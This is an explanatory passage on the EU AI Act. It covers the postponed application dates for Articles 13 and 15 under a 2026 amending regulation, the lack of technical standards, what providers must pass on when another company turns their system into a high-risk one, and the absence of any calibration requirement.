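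As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and some assessments of the risk of reoffending. For high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, these dates are 16 and 12 months later than the original ones. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

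One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards for providers to follow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared and the others were still in development.

The 2026 regulation also addresses how knowledge gets lost between companies. If a company turns another company's system into a high-risk one, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must tell it about the system's "known limitations and failure modes", unless the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A company that ignores this restriction would be responsible for the system's accuracy without any right to this information.

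Neither Article 13 nor Article 15 mentions calibration. A hospital that wants calibration figures for patients over 80 should therefore ask for them in its contract.
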